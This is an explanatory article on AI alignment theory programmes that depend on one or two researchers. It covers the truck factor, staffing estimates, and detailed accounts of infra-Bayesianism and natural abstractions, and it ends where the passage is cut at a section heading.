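# Alignment research programmes that depend on one or two people

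## What it means for a research programme to depend on one or two people

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than those people. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers change some part of an existing language model's training and measure how its behaviour changes. A smaller group works on alignment theory, using mathematics, philosophy and sometimes neuroscience to work out what very capable AI systems would be like and under what conditions they would be safe.

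Theorists tend to work alone or in very small groups, and several lines of alignment theory depend on one person or on one person and a close collaborator. If those people took other jobs, lost their funding, fell ill or changed their minds, the work might end.

A research programme is a line of research with its own central problem, methods and open questions. (People in the field usually say "agenda".) A programme's lead is the person who sets its direction and without whom the work would now slow sharply or stop; some programmes have two. Five programmes serve as the cases here:

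- Infra-Bayesianism, the core of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for it to model exactly.
- Natural abstractions, the programme of John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, is the study of whether different minds that observe the same world end up with the same concepts.
- Corrigibility as a singular target is Max Harms's proposal that developers should train an AI for corrigibility and nothing else, corrigibility being the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for the system.
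- Shutdownable agents through incomplete preferences is Elliott Thornley's attempt to design an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, and so has no reason to resist shutdown.
- Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's investigation of how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, in case someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) that learns in a similar way.

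Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, lists all five programmes as active, and an outsider can identify who leads each one. The programmes differ in what a successor would need to know. A successor to Kosoy would need a good deal of unusual mathematics, and a successor to Byrnes would need years of reading in neuroscience. The two corrigibility programmes are useful to compare because Harms and Thornley start from the same problem and arrive at different formalisms (mathematical definitions meant to capture an informal idea exactly enough to prove things about it).

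### The truck factor

Software engineers have had a name for this kind of dependence since about 2000, according to *Myth* (2024). The truck factor, or bus factor, of a project is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. The name refers to a developer being hit by a truck, but the usual definition, which *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) repeats, also covers developers who quit.

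The definition doesn't specify how to calculate the number. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes a widely used algorithm by Avelino and colleagues. It first identifies the experts on each file in the project using a score called degree of authorship, which depends on whether a developer created the file and how many of the later changes that developer made. The algorithm then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, counts the files without an expert, and repeats until more than half the files have none. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

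In an imaginary project with ten files, Anna is the only expert on six, Ben on three and Chloe on one. Losing Anna would leave more than half the files without anyone who knows them well, so the truck factor is one. The project depends on Anna even though three people work on it. *Myth* summarises a 2010 study by Ricca and colleagues, which measured 20 open-source projects and found that they typically relied on a few developers.

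The method does not carry over neatly to research. A code repository records who wrote every line, but there is no similar record of who understands a proof or why the lead wanted that theorem. The nearest equivalent would be a list of the programme's open problems and, for each, the people who could make progress on it without asking the lead. Authorship is a poor substitute, because a co-author may fully understand one lemma and have only a vague idea of where the programme is going.

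A truck factor also doesn't show what happens to a project after its key developers leave. Two projects with a truck factor of one can have quite different prospects after losing that one person. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) therefore uses a second term, "surviving system", for a project that loses all its key developers and then attracts new ones who take over its maintenance.

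### Leaving, loss and worth

Concentration risk is the expected loss of a programme's remaining value because too few people can continue it. It depends on how likely the lead is to leave, how much of the programme would be lost with them, and how much its remaining work is worth. These factors are easy to confuse because a story about a brilliant researcher working alone makes all three seem high.

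Leads often leave for reasons unrelated to the research. They get sick, have children, move countries, or take jobs with salaries that a grant cannot match. Funders also change their priorities, and if two collaborators live on the same grant, one decision removes both of them. Departures are not always final, at least in software. *Myth* cites a study by Calefato and colleagues in which developers who abandoned an open-source project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. The chance is probably lower in research, because a researcher who has taken a full-time post elsewhere has to resign from it first, while someone who contributes code in the evenings can start again after a few months.

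When a programme's lead leaves, the published theorems remain, but the lead's tacit knowledge is lost. This is whatever the lead knows about the programme and has not written down, such as which approaches failed and why, or which problem looks central but is a distraction. The survival share is the fraction of the programme's remaining value that other people would still realise after its leads had gone. A programme with a thorough textbook and two former students in good jobs might have a high survival share, and therefore a modest concentration risk, even if its lead is sure to retire next year.

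People disagree most about how much these programmes are worth. *PSA*, a short post of June 2026 about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, drew a long argument on this point. One commenter said theoretical alignment was in a slump. Five years earlier, the commenter said, researchers had assumed that AGI would require fundamental insight into intelligence, and that the same insight would show how to steer it. In this account, companies then built very capable systems by trial and error, using a great deal of data and computing power, and it became hard to see where the theory fitted. Someone replied by citing the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group whose methods are meant to apply directly to language models, and another commenter held that many theorists had expected language models to scale to AGI all along. If the first commenter is right about a given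 programme, little might be lost if its lead left.

The three questions also partly depend on one another. A lead usually knows better than anyone whether the work is succeeding. If a lead quits because the central conjecture turned out to be false, the programme had already lost most of its value, but a lead who quits because a grant ran out may leave a healthy programme behind. In both cases outsiders may see only that the lead has stopped posting, so a funder who wants to know the reason has to ask.

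### Why alignment theory is exposed

Arb Research lists nine entries in the group of topics that runs from agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is) through corrigibility to the learning-theoretic agenda. Eight of the nine include a staffing estimate, and none of these exceeds ten full-time equivalents. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, say they started it partly because there was no large organisation focused on alignment theory. They also think small teams succeed because of their research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures and low overhead. Opinionated leadership, however, is hard to separate from dependence on the leader.

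Training a successor takes years. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that people develop the judgement for this through long experience and intensive mentorship. A programme with one lead has only one possible mentor, who also has the least time to spare. Resolution does not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this will hurt people early in their careers.

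AI assistants might shorten the apprenticeship or make up for a missing colleague. Resolution is betting heavily on that kind of automation, although its founders concede that current models have less research judgement than the best human researchers. *The Plan* (2025), an update on the natural abstractions work, is more doubtful. It allows for handing some tasks to AI if time is short, but expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck because somebody still has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. On either view, a programme that lost its lead in 2026 would lose the judgement that AI is least able to supply.

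Theorists publish much of this research as posts on the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for alignment researchers. A post is quick to write and reaches interested readers the same day. But no editor makes the author restate definitions from earlier posts, no referee has to check the proof, and hardly any university teaches from the result. The author may be the only person who knows the order in which a newcomer should read the posts, and which of them the author no longer believes. There is also normally no vacancy to fill when an independent researcher on a grant leaves, whereas a university department can advertise a departing professor's job.

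Few outsiders check the work. Arb Research looked for published critiques of each entry and found one for the learning-theoretic agenda, one for brain-like AGI safety, one for the group that includes both corrigibility programmes, and four for natural abstractions. *Methodology*, the page on how Arb Research compiled the review, describes technical critiques as somewhat rare and the review's coverage of them as likely to be severely lacking. Even so, the low counts matter for succession as well as for quality, because a person who has read a programme closely enough to find its mistakes is one of the few who could take it over.

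### How many people there are

These are Arb Research's estimates for the entries that contain the five programmes, with one much larger entry for scale.

| Entry in the 2025 review | Estimated FTEs | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Infra-Bayesianism |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Byrnes's programme |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Wentworth and Lorell's programme |
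| Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 | Both corrigibility programmes |
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 | Training that adjusts the outputs of current models |

Iterative alignment is the everyday work of the teams at AI companies that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Arb Research qualifies its figure of 500 with "in some sense", and *Methodology* describes the work as enormous and leaderless, so no one person's resignation could end it. The comparison is still a little unfair, because an "agenda" in the review can be either a single coherent project or a label for common practice across a whole industry.

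The small numbers warrant more caution than the large one. The compilers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft, and then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts each knew. Six of the eight theory estimates are the same range, 1–10, which looks more like a label for "small" than a measurement. That is precise enough for most purposes but not for estimating a truck factor, because a programme with one researcher is in a very different position from one with ten.

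One correction suggests that the true figure may be near the bottom of the range. The 2024 edition of the review put Alex Altair's agent-foundations group, now called Dovetail, at 1–10 FTEs. Altair replied that he would call it 2, averaged over the year, and the compilers changed the entry. One case proves little, but a lead's count of his own group is better evidence than an outsider's range. The same edition also left out Byrnes's work until he mentioned it in the comments, an oversight that is hard to imagine for a 500-person programme.

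In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the group that pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. CORAL therefore had two researchers when Kosoy wrote the appeal, which raised nothing. The review's estimate of three for the agenda as a whole is compatible with this, since people outside CORAL also contribute.

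Even a perfect FTE count would not show how much a programme depends on one or two people. Three FTEs might be three full-time researchers or six half-time ones. The entries also overlap. Wentworth and Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory, so adding the rows would count some people twice. Behaviour alignment theory also groups researchers with quite separate proposals. Even if it really had ten FTEs, Harms and Thornley might each be the only person able to continue their own programme.

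The counts that appeared in 2026 are coarser. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *PSA* covers a narrower group: ARC, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. It names none of the five programmes, whose leads could at best come under "scattered people". *PSA* later called its original title unnecessarily provocative, and one commenter put the number of people doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred". Most of the gap comes from the definition, because the commenter's few hundred include people who study and improve current models in ways that might help with later ones, most of whom *PSA* leaves out.

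Whichever definition one uses, the field as a whole is growing by around 20% a year, according to *Methodology*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project, a £27m fund for alignment research, and announced 60 grantees. This pool of potential researchers is far larger than the table suggests. Many of them could do alignment research, but most likely very few could take up infra-Bayesianism at short notice.

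Growth may even make the leads more likely to leave. Resolution wants 40 to 80 FTEs within two years and intends to hire experienced researchers. Its founders acknowledge that such people are scarce, that this limits how fast funders can start new organisations, and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage. An organisation like this would want to hire a theorist with a decade of experience, who may be more likely to accept if their grant is about to end.

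## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy worked in the software industry, mostly on computer vision, before she turned to AI alignment. She told Will Petillo in an interview that she began the research in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI, later started paying for some of it, and support from the Long-Term Future Fund then let her work on it full time. The programme she built, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to define an agent mathematically, meaning any system that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of its world and uses it to make long-term plans. With such a definition, people could try to prove that a given way of aligning an AI works under clearly stated assumptions.

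The learning-theoretic agenda is named after learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computing time a learner needs to do well. Many guarantees in learning theory depend on an assumption that real-world agents can't satisfy. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a way to avoid that assumption.

### The missing hypothesis

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each one a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if the true environment is on the list, a condition that learning theorists call realizability. If it isn't, the agent can become very sure of a false hypothesis.

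Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about ten, so the agent will favour one of its two false hypotheses at odds of about a million to one.

It is easy to add 50% to a list of hypotheses about a coin, but an agent in the real world can't hold a complete description of everything that matters, because it is part of the environment it models and shares that environment with other agents as complicated as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy is in some known class. A strategy that learns to do well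 against everything in the class may not be in the class itself. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and it remains open in general.

The usual response is to assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed collection. Such guarantees are hard to get outside simple prediction tasks. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, they usually require an unmanageable amount of data.

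### Planning for the worst member of a set

Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis leave some things open. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.) The agent does not assign probabilities to the members. It judges each policy by the member under which that policy does worst, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

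$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[u \mid \pi]$$

Here π is a policy, C is the credal set and u is the agent's utility.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent can take a guaranteed 4 instead. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range puts the overall chance of heads at 0.5, values the bet at 5 and takes it. The infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at 3, because the chance of heads might be as low as 0.3, and takes the 4.

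No single probability, however pessimistic, can explain the cautious agent's choices. If the agent is instead offered a bet that pays 10 on tails, it will again prefer the 4, because the worst case is again 3. A Bayesian would turn down the bet on heads only if it thought the chance of heads was below 0.4, and the bet on tails only if it thought that chance was above 0.6, so it would not turn down both. If the cautious agent can have the two bets together, however, it values the pair at 10, since one of them is certain to pay.

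Kosoy and Pathak trace the decision rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it in 1989 from axioms about rational preference, and they credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set". Kosoy's programme adds a theory of learning. Suppose the agent plays the heads game repeatedly and has two hypotheses: the chance of heads stays between 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.6 and 0.8. The chance may change from toss to toss within whichever range is true. Under the lower range, the agent can guarantee an average of 4 a round by declining the bet, and under the higher range it can guarantee an average of 6 by betting. Its regret is how far its total earnings fall short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right range from the start.

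An agent with low regret doesn't have to predict the coin, and sometimes it doesn't even have to learn which range is true. If the chance of heads stays at 0.65, both hypotheses will fit the evidence forever, but an agent that keeps betting earns 6.5 a round, which is more than either hypothesis guaranteed.

### Sticking to a plan

A known weakness of agents that plan for the worst case is that new information can make them abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 10. Otherwise, the agent is told only that the ball isn't yellow, and receives 10 for correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black is better in the worst case. That plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, which covers 60 of the 90 balls whatever the ratio,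 so its expected payoff is 6.67. Planning to guess red wins if the ball is red or yellow, but there may be no yellow balls, so its expected payoff could be as low as 3.33.

Now the ball turns out not to be yellow. An agent that simply updates each distribution will notice that there might be no black balls, so guessing black could be worth nothing, while guessing red is still worth at least 3.33. It switches to red, even though it had planned for this news in advance.

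The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by keeping a record of what the agent would have earned in the cases the evidence has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the update adds the expected payoff from those outcomes to the offset. In the urn, a ratio with many yellow balls leaves few black ones but gives a large offset. The two effects cancel exactly, so guessing black is still worth 6.67 under every ratio and the agent sticks to its plan. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

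### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

Most of the early work on infra-Bayesianism appeared as long posts on the Alignment Forum. Since 2025, Kosoy and her collaborators have been stating their results in the standard form of learning theory, with regret bounds that specialists can check.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, gives conditions under which an agent with credal-set hypotheses can learn. The bounds depend on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the learner has a best guess about its environment, and an opponent may choose other environments that would look almost the same. The coefficient is the largest regret the opponent can force on a learner that chooses its actions as well as possible. If the coefficient is small, any environment in which the learner does badly must also look noticeably different from the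 guess, so the learner's mistakes show it that the guess is wrong. Earlier versions of the coefficient excluded every environment beyond a strict cut-off. Appel and Kosoy call theirs "fuzzy" because an environment at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half weight. The paper runs to more than 80 pages and appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the field's main venues.

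A hypothesis can also leave outcomes open in prediction problems that have no rewards or actions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that may give several answers at once. If the true rule is that a certain kind of sky brings rain or snow, and snow falls, a forecast of "rain or snow" is correct, but "rain, snow or sunshine" is a mistake because the rule excludes sunshine. Kosoy proves that, for every class of rules, the best possible learner makes either a fixed number of mistakes, about √N mistakes, or about N mistakes over N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

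None of these guarantees limits how long the learner has to compute, so a learner could meet them and still be too slow to use. Kosoy and Pathak addressed this problem in October 2026 for a simplified setting called robust linear bandits. In each round, the learner chooses an action. An adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees one outcome from it and collects a reward. The possible actions form a ball, and so do the possible outcomes. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome.

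Their learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing the combinations of action and average outcome it expects. It chooses the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, repeats that action for a while and averages the results. If the average falls outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, and the number of enlargements is limited to roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a preliminary version, each action lasts for a fixed number of rounds, and the regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). The final version lets the learner stop repeating an action as soon as the results look wrong, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do much better, because the setting includes ordinary linear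 bandits, for which √T is the known limit.

Several small changes to that setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no fast general method exists. One such change is to have the possible outcomes form a simplex (the natural shape for probabilities that must add up to one) instead of a ball. In these cases even planning is hard, so a learner that already knew the true hypothesis would still struggle to find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. They call the paper "a small step", and the hardness results support that description. One family of infra-Bayesian learners can run in reasonable time, but its nearest relatives probably can't, and an efficient learner for a world with other agents in it is still a long way off.

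Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, improved the bound to √T after they gave it their accumulated notes. That is a real contribution on a well-posed problem. Someone who took over the programme could presumably get similar help, but the model started from definitions, partial results and months of notes that people had produced. If the notes stayed private or went out of date, a successor would get much less from the same model.

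In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent that learns and acts by infra-Bayesian rules. It handles only simple problems in which the agent's choice does not affect the situation it faces next. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than standard agents, as one would expect from an agent designed around the worst case. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. The agent learned to take only the closed box. At this size the experiment mainly confirms that the definitions can be turned into a program, which nobody had done before.

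### How much the theory is worth

A worst-case agent makes sensible decisions only if its credal sets are sensible. If the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent would value the bet on heads at nothing and take a single penny instead. The theory therefore needs a class of hypotheses that is rich enough to describe something true about the real world, narrow enough to avoid such extreme caution, and simple enough to compute with. The 2026 results suggest that computational simplicity is the most restrictive of these conditions.

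David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory for several months with Kosoy as his mentor, published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023. One of his objections concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, the branch of the theory in which an agent cares about which computations the universe is running. In that framework an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, a restriction called the monotonicity principle. If a suffering mind is a computation, the agent could not prefer that it didn't exist. Matolcsi argued that the principle follows naturally from the worst-case approach, so better definitions would not easily remove it. The objection does not affect the bandit theorems, but it matters a good deal for the more ambitious part of the agenda, where a formal agent is supposed to have something like human values.

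A more common doubt is whether any of this applies to the systems companies are building, which learn through deep neural networks. Kosoy replied in the interview with Petillo that nobody yet has a mathematical theory of why deep learning works. She hopes other people will find one and that it will fit into hers. She also wants her theory to cover algorithms that don't exist yet, and human beings, because an AI that learns human values needs some account of what a human is trying to do. She doubts that language models' imitation of people will carry over to tasks far beyond anything people have done, where a powerful AI would most need to be reliable.

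This is a reasonable case for doing the work, but the work needs enough time. Kosoy said in the same interview that she expected multiple decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk. MIRI, her long-time supporter, had meanwhile moved into outreach and policy because its leaders thought there was too little time left for theory. If MIRI is right, little would be lost if the programme ended, since its results would come too late anyway. The loss would be very large on the view of Kosoy, who has called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem.

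### CORAL's people and money

CORAL consisted of Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy appealed on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher. The appeal, which was online by March 2026, was unsuccessful. She wanted to cover one person's salary, overheads and travel for about a year. She wrote that the most likely causes of failure included not finding a suitable researcher and hiring one who wasn't skilled enough.

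Kosoy had tried to recruit before, in April 2022, when *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* advertised a remote position at ALTER, a charity in Israel, with money from the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed that November.

The group was not short of money in absolute terms. It had spent about 400,000 US dollars in the year before the Manifund appeal, from five sources:

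- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder;
- a donor lottery run by Effective Ventures;
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
- MIRI;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

CORAL's funding is less secure than its list of five funders suggests. One of the five is a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly drawn winner decides where it all goes, so CORAL can't expect to receive that money again. MIRI has changed its priorities. The grants from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to Kosoy personally, so if she left, that income would probably go with her, leaving Appel to manage on the rest.

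A third researcher, Vinayak Pathak, did arrive. Pathak is the corresponding author of the October 2026 paper and gives CORAL as his only affiliation. The paper's funders are ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation that was not among the earlier five. Pathak may well hold the job that the appeal described, although the affiliation could also reflect a shorter or part-time role. Either way, the group found someone who needed little basic training. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists work by Pathak at the field's main conferences since 2020, including two papers at COLT in 2025.

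### Lectures, mentoring and possible successors

A year before that paper was under way, Kosoy had tried to train several people at once. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) describes her plan to take two to four mathematicians or computer scientists for the summer, pay them a stipend, speak to each every week and bring everyone together for a fortnight in Israel or Europe. Applicants had to have proved original theorems and would sit a test. While applications were open, Kosoy described interest as modest and asked people who had decided against applying to tell her why. She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding.

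Someone named Vinayak Pathak, one of the few people who commented on the announcement, wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application. Kosoy added examples to the post. If this is the same Pathak, as seems very likely, the cancelled programme may have helped CORAL find its third researcher.

Kosoy has also mentored in programmes run by other people. She mentored in the agent foundations track of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, as MATS's *Agent Foundations* records. At least five of her scholars' projects there became models for the 2025 proposal. In 2026 she signed up to mentor in the PIBBSS summer fellowship, after which exceptional participants might receive a paid fellowship at CORAL. For people who study alone, she has posted online a reading list from November 2023 and a set of video lectures from October 2024.

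The most encouraging sign is that people now take up the ideas without Kosoy. The work by Aryal and colleagues came from SPAR, another mentoring programme, where Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago supervised 14 people in several countries. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author. Rapoport had been a mentee a year earlier on a different project, run by the agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski and described in his *Understanding Trust Project Update*. For the motivation and the existing theory, the group relied partly on introductions that Brittany Gelb had published in 2025. So people other than the founders can explain infra-Bayesianism well enough for strangers to program with it, although programming a known definition is much easier than finding a new one.

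Few people are candidates to direct the wider agenda. Appel, who wrote or co-wrote the foundational 2020 posts and the 2025 COLT paper, is the obvious one. Pathak has proved new theorems in the bandit setting, but one paper isn't enough to tell whether he could direct the agenda or would want to. Gelb knows the theory well enough to teach it. Gergely Szücs and Marcus Ogren have also worked on parts of the agenda, but neither co-wrote the 2025 or 2026 papers.

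Kosoy could also find a different kind of reader at her university. She is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and says that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL are the same. Moran co-wrote a well-known paper on hypotheses that may answer "don't know". Kosoy and Pathak describe it as the most notable earlier work on partial hypotheses. Members of such a group could check the proofs and might find the open problems interesting for their own sake, but they would have no particular reason to pursue the ones that matter for alignment.

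### If Kosoy left

The robust-bandit work would be the easiest part to continue. Its definitions take a couple of pages, the theorems have been through peer review or are in a form that reviewers can judge, and Kosoy and Pathak end with specific questions, such as whether their fast method extends to the broader setting that Appel and Kosoy studied. A good learning theorist could start on these questions without speaking to anyone at CORAL. Some of the wider agenda's questions also appear outside CORAL. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of research problems, includes the problem of finding a way to describe hypotheses that an agent could learn and plan with in a reasonable time, and gives two of Kosoy's constructions as possible starting points.

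The rest is much more fragile. Kosoy's proposed projects for the 2025 programme included metacognitive agents (which reason about their own reasoning), a compositional theory of control and an infinite version of a central construction in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Participants would typically take an existing idea from the agenda and write a more detailed or rigorous explanation "than currently exists". For metacognitive agents, she referred applicants to a few comments under one of her posts. An outsider could find those comments but would struggle to tell which ideas she had already tested.

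These are also the parts that connect the mathematics to safe AI. Physicalist superimitation, which the Manifund appeal names as a candidate protocol for aligning an AI, needs an agent that can locate a human in a physical description of the world and work out what that person wants. Efficient bandit algorithms are far from providing that ability. Without Kosoy, Appel would be the only person with a long record of work on the foundations, and if their shared funding ended, there might be nobody. Learning theorists would probably keep proving theorems about robust bandits, because the problems are good ones, but after a few years very few of them would remember that the theorems were connected to alignment.

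## Natural abstractions

Kosoy studies how an agent should learn, while John Wentworth and David Lorell study what it will end up knowing, whatever method it uses. They start from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that different minds in the same world converge on similar concepts because the structure of the world favours those concepts. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that learned from video of ordinary life would probably have something close to our concepts of a tree and a chair, even if it worked nothing like a brain.

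The standard example, which Wentworth and Lorell use in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, is a gas in a box. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how fast they are moving. An observer who starts with even a tiny uncertainty will soon know nothing useful about individual molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box don't change, so after a short time they are all that anyone, even a superintelligence, can use to predict the gas. Any mind that wants to predict it therefore has a reason to keep track of the same few quantities.

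It is much less clear that an argument like this works for dogs, money or kindness. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that concepts converge more widely. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the candidates for its meaning before they heard it. Researchers have also looked inside neural networks and found concepts that people recognise, and different modern networks seem to represent the world in similar ways. This suggests that convergence is common, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will turn up in any particular AI.

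### Why alignment might need it

Wentworth came to the subject by asking what an agent is. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, covers his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with examples including *E. coli* and financial markets. Around the end of each year he publishes a statement of his alignment strategy. The 2023 version of *The Plan* is still the fullest, and he writes the later updates for readers who already know it.

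The plan starts with clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction. Researchers could then build interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a neural network) that keep working when the network changes. They would use these tools to look through an AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal, and then "retarget the search". This means finding the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal and pointing it at the chosen concept.

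The last step depends heavily on the hypothesis, because the search can only be pointed at what people want if the AI has a corresponding concept and people can recognise it. Wentworth argues that people can't say much about what a network represents until they know what kinds of patterns the world contains.

Wentworth has put the chance at roughly 10% that an AI with human concepts could learn what people want from ordinary training with rewards, which would make alignment easy. He expects the concepts of AIs and humans to converge, but thinks it will be hard to get an AI to pursue the right one.

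He also doesn't expect events to follow the plan exactly. He and Lorell look for obstacles that many plans would run into, and they think the most common one is the lack of a theory of abstraction. If they are right about that, their work could be useful even if nobody retargets a search.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematical version of a natural abstraction is called a natural latent. It has to satisfy two conditions over the parts of some system. Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another given the latent. Redundancy means that each part is enough on its own to recover the latent. For two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, the conditions are:

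$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the functions that recover the latent from each part.

If a coin of unknown bias in fact lands heads 70% of the time, each half of a 1,000-flip sequence will usually contain between 330 and 370 heads. Someone who saw only the first or second half would therefore estimate the bias at between 66% and 74%. Either half nearly determines the bias, which gives approximate redundancy.

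The coin satisfies mediation exactly. If you don't know the bias, the first half is strong evidence about the second, because after seeing 350 heads you should expect about 350 more. Once you know the bias is 70%, your prediction for the second half is the same whether the first half had 340 heads or 360.

Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. A complete record of the first half satisfies mediation, because it leaves nothing more to learn from that half, but you couldn't reconstruct the order of those 500 flips from the second half. You can work out from either half which side came up more often overall, unless the coin is close to fair, but this summary fails mediation. Even if you know that heads came up more often, you should expect more heads in the second half after a first half with 450 heads than after one with 300.

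The choice of parts also matters. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so it can't serve as one of the parts. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same problem for 1,000 die rolls and recommend treating them as two blocks of 500, because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

Errors are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the worked example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely at the outset. If you have seen only the second batch, your remaining uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first averages 0.058 bits. Most of that comes from the rare coins that are nearly fair. The main theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

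An earlier introduction, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the idea to the concept of a dog. The parts are individual dogs, and the latent is whatever is true of dogs in general. You can learn most of it from a few dogs, and after that you learn little about one dog from another.

The conditions fit less well if the parts are the atoms of a single dog. You can't tell from any one atom that it belongs to a dog, so strict redundancy fails, yet you could remove a great many atoms and still recognise the animal. An alternative condition is that any random 2% of the atoms be enough. When a reader raised the problem, the reply called it an active topic and explained why this obvious fix doesn't work. A message can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts are enough to recover it and any smaller collection gives no information about it. However, each part would have to hold an enormous amount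 of information, so limiting how much the parts can hold might make the condition work.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

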